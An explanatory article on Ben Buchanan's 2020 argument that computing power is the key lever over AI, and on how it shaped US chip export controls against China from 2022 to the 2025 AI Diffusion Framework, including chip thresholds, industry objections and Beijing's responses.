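# Ben Buchanan on Compute Governance and US Chip Export Controls Against China

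## Buchanan's 2020 case for computing power as a policy lever

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence who helped design the Biden administration's limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. In 2020, before he joined the government, he argued in print that computing power gives the United States more leverage over AI than data or algorithms do. Computing power, or compute, is the processing that trains and runs AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. Compute governance means using control over those chips and data centers to pursue policy aims. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists among those aims limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other states. Buchanan's argument concerns competition with China.

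Before he turned to computing power, Buchanan wrote about hacking. His first two books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* and *The Hacker and the State*, deal with cyber operations between states. In 2020 he was teaching at Georgetown University and working at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group on technology and national security. He then spent the four Biden years in the White House. He was director for technology and national security on the National Security Council and then White House special advisor for AI, according to *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He is now an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Ben Buchanan*.

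In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and other AI and cybersecurity companies. Anthropic did not exist in 2020, so this tie has no bearing on his original argument. But it does matter for his later judgments of how well the argument has held up, especially because he considers research by people who later founded Anthropic to be his strongest technical evidence.

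### The AI triad

In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan summarized modern AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called the three inputs the AI triad. IBM's Deep Blue, an older kind of AI that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied in advance, whereas a machine learning system works out its own rules from examples.

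Buchanan repeatedly used GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, as an example. The engineers started with almost a trillion words of data and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. Governments can influence the supply of data by collecting it, opening public records to researchers, or restricting what companies may gather.

The algorithm predicted the next word using about 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A government influences algorithms mostly through people, by funding research and by training researchers or admitting them to the country. It has little control over the methods they develop, since other laboratories can learn a good method from a published paper.

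Compute is the processing that turns data and an algorithm into a working system, which can take days on high-performance machines. A government can subsidize chip factories, pay for researchers' computer time, or stop chips from leaving the country.

Buchanan wrote that computer scientists had long used the division, and ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101* credits him with popularizing it. His emphasis on hardware also had precedents. Hwang (2018) had argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that chips influence how fast machine learning progresses and which methods researchers choose.

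### Why chips, and why the United States

Buchanan went beyond the triad by ranking its inputs in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 and reprinted in full by Al Majalla. He wrote that policy debate had focused on algorithms and on data, which was endlessly compared to oil. China was strong in both, he argued, because its bureaucracy gathered data on a huge scale and its companies had made notable advances in algorithms. Compute got little attention because people took it for granted, much as few laptop owners know the speed of their processor.

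Buchanan's argument starts from the growing demand for computing power. Citing OpenAI, he noted that the compute used in top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, would account for only an eightfold increase over that period. He also pointed to developers' growing ability to train one system on many chips at once, and to chips designed for machine learning. GPT-3 needed the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

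A new factory for such chips cost more than $20 billion, some of the machines cost more than $100 million each, and the cost of a factory was doubling every four years. The producers that could afford this were mostly in the United States and allied or friendly places. American companies dominated chip design software. The leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment.

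China had been trying to catch up in chipmaking since 1977. In 2014 it began a new attempt with a national investment fund meant to help it meet 80 percent of its own chip demand by 2030. It still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the chips produced in China.

From this Buchanan concluded that the United States and its allies could slow China's AI development by withholding chips or the machines that make them. He leaned toward withholding the machines, because cutting off Western chips would remove competition and might help a Chinese chip industry grow, while China was less likely to develop the equipment by itself. He also thought that time to act was probably running out. He paired the controls with support for Western chipmakers and affordable compute for academic researchers, few of whom could have paid to train a model like GPT-3.

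Buchanan's article contains all of those steps, but later writers on compute governance added the claim that chips are easier to govern because they are physical objects. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and many people can use the copies at once. A chip sits in one place, draws power, and comes from one of a few factories, so officials can count chips and refuse them to a buyer. The compute used in training can also be counted. CNAS cites the October 2023 executive order, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times GPT-3's total. President Trump has since repealed those requirements.

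Chips will always be physical, and any government with chips on its territory can use that fact. The American advantage that Buchanan described may not last, because it depends on China staying behind and on other governments cooperating. In his own example, the first Trump administration stopped the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China in 2018 by pressuring the Netherlands, where the seller was based.

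### The scaling laws

Buchanan's case depended largely on extra compute continuing to produce better AI. He told ChinaTalk that in 2021 he believed it would but "couldn't prove to anyone" that he was right. Two developments in 2020 had convinced him. One was GPT-3, which suggested that large investments brought large returns in capability. CSET reports that 88 percent of readers took some of GPT-3's text for human writing. The other was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic.

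The paper is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided the developer also enlarges the model and its data to match. In symbols, with *L* for loss and *C* for compute:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11 percent. At a loss of 2.0, a model's uncertainty about the next word-piece equals that of a choice among e^2.0, or about 7.4, equally likely options. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.78 and the number of options to 5.9. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

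Chips are a policy lever because the returns to computing power were dependable but very expensive. A developer who cannot buy ten times as much computing power has to find the 11 percent gain it would bring some other way.

Developers have acted on the 2020 evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since then. By the 2020 formula, that growth alone would lower loss by about 8 percent a year. Buchanan said in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years.

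The curve has since bent. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own loss measurements, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed them for the evaluation group METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since a break in February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. (These are absolute amounts on one company's code, so they do not compare directly with the 11 percent above.)

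Under the 2020 formula, steady growth in compute cannot produce a break like that, so something else must have contributed. With steady growth, loss would fall by the same percentage each year, and the yearly drop would shrink slightly. To make loss fall seven times faster with chips alone, a developer would have to raise its annual compute growth factor to roughly the seventh power, from Epoch AI's figure of fivefold to about 78,000-fold.

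The cause of the jump is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. The commenter does not claim to know this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, part of the jump came from delayed scaling and part from better methods. The published numbers show that loss is still falling fast, but they do not separate the two, so they are weak evidence of how much of the fall is due to chips.

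Loss also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he calls loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's curve in December.

### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

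If a system's performance comes from three inputs together, more of one can make up for less of another. The triad allows for this, and it is the weak point in a policy that restricts only compute. A simple way to see it is to put an efficiency term *A*, for the quality of the algorithms, into the formula:

*L* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^(−0.05)

A laboratory that makes its algorithms five times as efficient needs only a fifth of the chips to reach the same loss. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* gives the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and now takes 100.

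Measured gains can be much larger. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarizes a METR study of a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time 31-fold on the same hardware. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips would reach the rival's present level in about 15 months. However, the contest is small and has a single fixed target, so frontier training may not improve as quickly.

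Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress in AI depends less and less on computing power alone, because developers can improve their algorithms and model designs. The controls may even speed up this shift. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese laboratories' focus on efficiency partly to their limited access to chips, and DeepSeek's models later became the best-known example. Buchanan warned in 2020 that controls could spur Chinese chipmaking, but his article doesn't warn that they could also spur better algorithms.

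If both sides use the same algorithms, more chips remain an advantage however efficient the methods become. *A* cancels out of the formula, and the side with ten times the chips still has a loss 11 percent lower. Compute also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments to do so. Buchanan touches on this in his article when he complains that the price of compute was limiting the pace and depth of academic research.

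The reply supports the view that chip controls can help a government stay ahead of China even while algorithms improve. But a government cannot rely on them to deny China a specific military use permanently, because a capability that requires a giant data center this year will require a smaller one later. Buchanan's later account fits the more modest aim of staying ahead. He told ChinaTalk that the best defense of the policy is that it "buys us time", and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

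### Licenses, BIS and the foreign direct product rule

The legal tool for this already existed in US export controls, which usually take the form of license requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and a company must apply to BIS before shipping a listed item to a restricted country or buyer. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. Some rules carry a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants can expect a refusal. Suppliers also need a license to provide certain goods to the companies and organizations on BIS's Entity List.

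Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where American export law does not ordinarily apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, a chip made abroad can need a US license if it was made using American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Few advanced chips are made without these because the United States has a strong position in design software and chipmaking equipment. The rule's reach therefore depends on the supply chain that Buchanan described in 2020.

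The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the first package of chip controls unilateral but extraterritorial, and says it dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. Buchanan told CSIS in December 2024 that Washington acted first and the two countries then joined. The administration negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking equipment, the input he had thought most promising in 2020, rather than using the rule to impose a blanket ban. He later said equipment was one of the areas where he would have liked to move faster.

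Buchanan has also said that the best argument against the controls is that the government cannot enforce them, because target companies will work through subsidiaries and BIS is chronically short of money. He says he never heard opponents make this argument at the time. He rejects its conclusion but says he would have built up enforcement.

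## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Buchanan had already published his argument about computing power when he joined the White House in 2021, and the government took almost two years to act on it. He told ChinaTalk that the effort began with him and a small group of staff who shared his view: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. When CSIS asked him where the controls came from, he credited a group, "myself included, but certainly not limited to me." He credits President Biden and Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, with the decision, saying they heard the group out while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the White House's attention.

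Other departments then had to agree. Buchanan calls this a slog, and remembers someone in a meeting telling "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that government was about practice. He still thinks the process was fair, because the White House was proposing to cut a country of 1.4 billion people off from an important technology, at the expense of Nvidia, an American company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

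Sullivan previewed the policy in a September 2022 speech. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* quotes him as saying of technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, contrasts this with the earlier idea of staying about two generations ahead, which he says became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed. Buchanan describes his position as "maximalist" and says that Sullivan had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not. The Commerce Department released the rule on October 7, 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out.

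### The 2022 test and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. Sellers could expect BIS to refuse most applications.

One condition was speed, which BIS measured by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. It set the limit at 4,800. BIS included the length because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both score 4,800.

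The other condition was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second, not counting connections to memory. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results, so they spend more time waiting when the links are slow.

Nvidia's A100, then the most widely used chip for training AI, only just reached both limits. It scores 4,992 for speed, 4 percent over the limit, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which has the same processor but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It also slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version in China as the H800. A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 without one and without reducing their calculating speed for AI work.

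A developer can make up for slower links by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security came to accept that the loss in performance was small, writing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

### The 2023 test and the H20

BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the interconnect condition, kept the speed limit of 4,800 and renamed the speed measure total processing performance (TPP):

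TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because chipmakers count each step as two operations. BIS also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and only area made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts.

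The density limit keeps chipmakers from evading the limit on total processing performance (TPP) just by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose that Nvidia cut the H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958 and fall under the TPP limit, but a buyer of all four would have the original computing power. Each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would be the same as the whole chip's. To lower the density, a chipmaker has to get less performance out of each square millimeter, which makes computing power more expensive.

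For data-center chips, the 2023 rule has two tiers:

- A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A seller must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer if the chip's TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92.

Chips for consumer products are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Chips above that threshold need only the notification, which affects a small number of high-end gaming chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rule also covers more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, to limit smuggling and purchases through third countries.

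The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, assuming a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips zeros. The rules do not allow this shortcut, so the figure has to be halved before it is multiplied by 16. The H20's speed and link figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the die areas of the H100 and H20 come from TechPowerUp. The A100 and A800 figures are those published by Nvidia.

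| Chip | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |

The densities for the H100 and H20 match those in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

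Under the 2023 rule, the A800's speed and density are each high enough to require a license. The same is true of the H800, which has the H100's speed and die.

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule, and it also falls just outside the notification tier. It meets the density requirement of the first notification test, but its TPP of 2,368 is below the required 2,400. It meets the TPP requirement of the second, but its density of 2.9 is below the required 3.2. If the chip had been 2 percent faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported within weeks of the rule that Nvidia already had samples and was "perfectly straddling the line."

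The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed, so it is a poor chip for training. When a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's parameters out of memory to produce each new word, so its speed is often limited by the memory rather than the processor. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, against about 3.35 for the H100. That difference of roughly a fifth is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate that one of Nvidia's new chips for China ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

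Neither rule restricted chips based on their memory speed. The officials who wrote the rules were mainly concerned with training, and the 2023 test worked as intended on the H20 in that respect. The omission mattered more as developers used more of their computing power to run models. The Trump administration required licenses for the H20 in April 2025, and its later decisions on selling the chip are part of the dispute over DeepSeek.

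### Chipmaking equipment and memory

A ban on chip sales gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own, as Buchanan had warned in 2020. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted the machines they would need. It covered equipment for making logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better and advanced versions of two kinds of memory chip. It also required Americans to get a license before helping a Chinese factory make such chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for. As a result, American companies had to pull staff out of Chinese factories. BIS gave easier terms to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, judging their applications case by case.

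In 2023, BIS changed these controls through a separate rule, which added types of equipment and extended the license requirements to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies make many of the other chipmaking tools. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Buchanan told CSIS that his colleagues would be proudest of the allies' cooperation, of everything in the record, but that he could take "no personal credit for it" because he left equipment to other experts.

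The allies' delay gave Chinese factories most of a year to buy chipmaking equipment. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, said these exports to China doubled after the controls came in. He also pointed out that BIS might restrict one of a company's factories and leave the one across the street free to buy.

On December 2, 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that chipmakers package with AI processors, to its export controls. The control applied to HBM sold separately, so it did not stop sales of the H20, which comes with its memory attached. It was aimed at Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and need foreign memory for them. Buchanan did not work on this rule. He told CSIS that it was a response to the technology, since HBM was already becoming important in 2022 and had quickly become more important since.

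### What Buchanan would change

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would like a second try at the technical details. He would have used performance density in 2022 and restricted HBM sooner.

The table shows that the earlier density test, with the 2023 threshold of 5.92, would have required licenses for the A800 and H800 from the start. Chinese companies would have lost a year of legal purchases. The test would not have covered the H20, and restricting HBM sooner would not have stopped that chip either, unless the rule had also covered memory inside finished products.

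Buchanan is less definite about equipment. A more aggressive policy would have used the foreign direct product rule to ban all sales of chipmaking machines to China. He calls this "probably one option" and does not quite say that he would have taken it. A blanket ban would have closed the gap that Schneider described, and Washington would not have had to wait for allied rules. It would also have imposed American law on Dutch and Japanese companies without their governments' agreement, when the United States needed those governments to help with enforcement.

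Buchanan would also have strengthened enforcement. He thinks the government can build the capacity it lacks, so he rejects the argument that it cannot police the rules. His evidence is that the administration hired probably more than a thousand people to work on AI across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. That shows the government can recruit quickly, but not whether BIS, the agency that enforces the chip rules, can do the same.

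At CSIS, Buchanan accepted that the policy's strategic logic would be in danger without robust enforcement. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, raised reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The 2023 rule had already given chip factories a list of warning signs to look for in their orders. Buchanan would not discuss particular cases, but said the government had to keep acting in this area. BIS set out additional checks for chip factories in January 2025.

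### A justification that does not depend on AGI

Buchanan argues that the controls make sense whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told ChinaTalk that officials had justified the controls by citing the chips' uses in nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other areas, before even considering very powerful AI. He called everything in that justification "completely true."

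The text of the 2022 rule supports his account of what officials argued. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited concerns about the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, the collection and analysis of intelligence, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also mentioned AI, mostly as a way to improve military planning, logistics and autonomous systems. BIS said it was restricting sales to the whole country rather than only to its military because earlier controls applied only when a seller knew that a product was for a banned use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which shares technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, made that hard to know.

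Chhabra told ChinaTalk that language models were a big focus in 2022, and that nuclear modeling was the easiest use for people to understand. He agreed that China's weapons designers use such chips, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls." In the same conversation, Schneider guessed that between 0.5 and 2 percent of the chips go to nuclear modeling or similar work.

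If that is roughly right, the nuclear argument cannot justify the policy on its own. A weapons laboratory needs few chips and has government backing, so it will probably get them even under a strict ban. A ban works better against a company that needs a hundred thousand chips to train a model. The controls are therefore worthwhile mainly if AI trained on that scale matters to national security, as Buchanan argued in 2020. He is right that this does not require AGI, since better cyberattacks or faster intelligence analysis would be enough. But it does require a forecast about AI, which in 2022 was harder to defend than the facts about nuclear weapons. By 2023 BIS was making the case openly, and the new rule referred to "frontier" AI models and their military uses.

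### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Nvidia objected early, warning investors in August 2022 that about $400 million in sales that quarter was at risk after the government told it by letter to stop unlicensed sales of the A100 and H100 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies. Other commenters complained about complexity and asked for more notice. BIS replied in its 2023 rule text that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and was trying to keep the rules narrow. It said six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

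Paul Triolo makes the fullest version of the industry's case in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026). Triolo leads technology policy work at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a firm that advises companies on China. He argues that American companies lose revenue in China and so have less to spend on research, while Chinese toolmakers win those customers and then compete abroad. He cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the controls imposed significant costs on the American companies making the restricted technology. He adds that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis in 2022.

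Triolo also objects to fixed technical limits, because BIS had to keep changing them as Nvidia redesigned its chips. One alternative he presents is a sliding scale, in which the limit rises as the best chips improve. That would in effect bring back the policy of staying a set distance ahead. A fixed limit of 4,800 lets the gap widen every time Nvidia releases a faster chip, which is an advantage for anyone who wants as large a lead as possible.

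Buchanan's reply is mostly about how the decision was made. He told ChinaTalk that Nvidia and other big companies "were not happy," and that corporate lobbying is partly legitimate but can also harm national security. He thinks the decision was based mostly on the facts, and the policy survived. He does not address the point about revenue, but Nvidia's later growth partly does. The company was worth about $500 billion when the group was working on the controls and $5 trillion by late 2025, so lost Chinese sales plainly did not leave it short of money for research. Triolo's argument is stronger for toolmakers, which have had no comparable boom to make up for lost customers.

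Chhabra addresses the question of substitutes more directly than Buchanan does. He told ChinaTalk that China's practice in one industry after another has been to "buy it until you can make it," and that the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei had already convinced Beijing not to depend on American technology. On this view, the controls affect how quickly China can replace American chips but have little effect on whether it tries. Triolo would reply that the controls have sped up the replacement. Both could be right, because a ban on chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes those chips harder to produce.

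### How Beijing sees the controls

In a 2025 interview, *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein pressed Buchanan on Beijing's view that the controls are hostile. Buchanan cited a May 2024 meeting in Geneva where American and Chinese officials talked about AI. He had given CSIS a similar example a few months earlier, noting that China was one of the 123 co-sponsors of the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI.

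Both examples are evidence that the controls did not end contact between the two governments, but they are weak evidence of how Beijing regards the controls, since rivals often talk to each other. China's trade policy is a better guide. In April 2025, Beijing began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and for magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems contain. Triolo considers this a response to the chip controls and says that Beijing had been preparing it since 2022. The sweeping tariffs that President Trump had announced two days earlier may also have been a cause. But if Triolo is even partly right, the chip controls contributed to Chinese restrictions on materials that the American military needs.

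## The AI Diffusion Framework and chips sent to other countries

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 dealt mainly with sales to China, to Chinese-owned companies and to countries where American officials saw a high risk of resale. A company in Singapore or Brazil could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license. It could then smuggle them into China, or keep them in its own data center and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet, which is called remote access. Controls on shipments to China don't apply to remote access because the chips never enter the country.

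Officials also cared about where companies would build the largest AI data centers. The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Framework. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists keeping most of these data centers in the United States and allied countries as one of the framework's aims. Buchanan gave CSIS a historical reason for this concern in December 2024, saying that the United States had sent chip manufacturing overseas and regretted it.

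In the same interview, Gregory Allen mentioned a report that the United Arab Emirates had received licenses for Nvidia chips to use in data centers it would build with Microsoft. He asked what principles should guide such decisions. Buchanan said that "above all" the chips must not end up in China. The government therefore wanted to know where chips were going and who was using them, and would "probably have some thoughts on the number of chips." He also said there were good reasons to have some data centers abroad. The framework came out five weeks later and covered all these points.

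### Three groups of countries

BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In 2022, BIS had justified its controls largely by citing nuclear weapons and military modernization. Its justification for the framework began with the most capable AI models, which it said could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

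The framework required a license to send the fastest data-center chips to any country in the world. How easily a buyer could get one, or avoid needing one, depended on the group into which BIS (2025) put its country:

- **Partners.** Companies located and headquartered in 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy without a license after signing a certificate.
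- **Arms-embargoed countries.** Buyers in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. So could companies headquartered there, wherever they operated.
- **Everyone else.** BIS would normally approve licenses until a country's newly licensed chips reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, counted from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse.

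BIS exempted small orders. A buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and these chips did not count toward its country's cap.

Large data center operators could apply for approved status. A company from a partner country could get a single approval covering most of the world if it put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other operators could get approval for one country at a time, with a separate cap for each country.

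Approved operators had to meet detailed security standards. Their server rooms could not have windows and needed a roving guard or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. An operator with approval for a single country also had to show that it could verify its chips had not left that country. BIS suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

### What Poland could have bought

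Poland was in the middle group. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national cap comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips.

The table converts the other limits in the same way.

| Route | Limit (TPP) | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licenses, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if Poland gave Washington security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
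| Operator approved for Poland, per company by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

The limit for a company with worldwide approval depended on its size. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland. Faster chips used up more of each limit, so a chip with twice the H100's TPP would halve the numbers in the table.

The well-known limit of about 50,000 chips applied only to buyers without special status. Approved operators' chips did not count toward it, and a single approved operator could have installed more than six times that number. But approval for a single country generally also required an agreement between its government and the US government, so Poland could not have used that route by itself.

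At 40 percent of their rated speed, an assumed but realistic rate for a large training run, 49,900 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. That was the threshold for reporting a model under the 2023 executive order. The base cap would therefore still have let a middle-group country train a strong model if several owners pooled their chips, but it would have ruled out hosting the much larger clusters that came later.

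### Model weights and rented chips

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The framework required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS would normally refuse licenses for exports to companies headquartered outside the partner countries. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that models with freely available weights were exempt.

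The control also had a lower limit that moved with the best published model. It did not cover a closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match that published model. An open release by any company, including a Chinese one, could therefore have exempted some American models. This makes sense, because there is little point in guarding a model when an equally good one is free to download.

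The framework did less to restrict rented chips. Approved operators needed permission to train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside the partner countries. They could still rent out chips for running models, and BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. A Chinese company still had ways to run a model abroad or train one below the threshold.

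### Buchanan's defense and the companies' objections

Buchanan has said little about the framework in public. He gave his fullest defense of it at a Johns Hopkins symposium in April 2025, which Combs (2025) reported in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*. Buchanan said that if computing power is so fundamental to AI, and the United States and its allies have such an advantage in it, "then we should be careful where we send this." He added that Nvidia had not suffered, because demand for AI chips was extraordinary, and that Chinese chips had not caught up in quality or processing power.

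Buchanan is applying his 2020 argument to the whole world. The argument supports some control over exports to third countries, but he doesn't explain in this speech or the CSIS interview why BIS chose those 18 partners or a cap of 790 million.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the framework a "200-plus-page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review." His complaint about secrecy is only partly fair, because BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comment and to comply, though it had already written the rule. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff singled out the use of the same cap for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands," and predicted a compliance nightmare for companies and BIS alike. The exemption for small orders would have spared most ordinary buyers from the cap, but a mid-sized cloud company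 in India would have had to compete with every other Indian buyer for the same 49,900 chips or go through the approval process.

The groups also offended governments that considered themselves close to Washington. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were not partners. Poland and Greece, both NATO allies, were in the middle group along with Israel and Switzerland. Fear of smuggling to China can hardly explain all of these choices. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) offers a better explanation: the framework was also meant to promote American products and give Washington leverage for deals with individual countries. Putting friendly countries in the middle group gave Washington this leverage because they had to negotiate for a bigger cap, which they had reason to resent.

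The most strategically important objection was that the caps would help China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that China would spread its own AI technology as it had spread its 5G telecoms equipment a decade earlier. Oracle's Ken Glueck and the Semiconductor Industry Association also warned of losing markets to competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the framework held back the spread of American technology.

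The Biden White House said it wanted that spread too. In its fact sheet, as summarized by SecureWorld (2025), it spoke of making the world's AI "run on American rails." The two sides disagreed about whether buyers would accept American conditions or go elsewhere, which depends on whether another supplier has something competitive to sell. Huawei did in 5G equipment, but Buchanan thought Chinese AI chips were not yet competitive. If he was right, few countries would have switched while the first caps were in force. The framework also discouraged large operators from switching, because they had to eliminate their dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment to get approval. The critics' warning is more convincing over a longer period, because a country that cannot count on American supplies has a reason to help a Chinese supplier get started.

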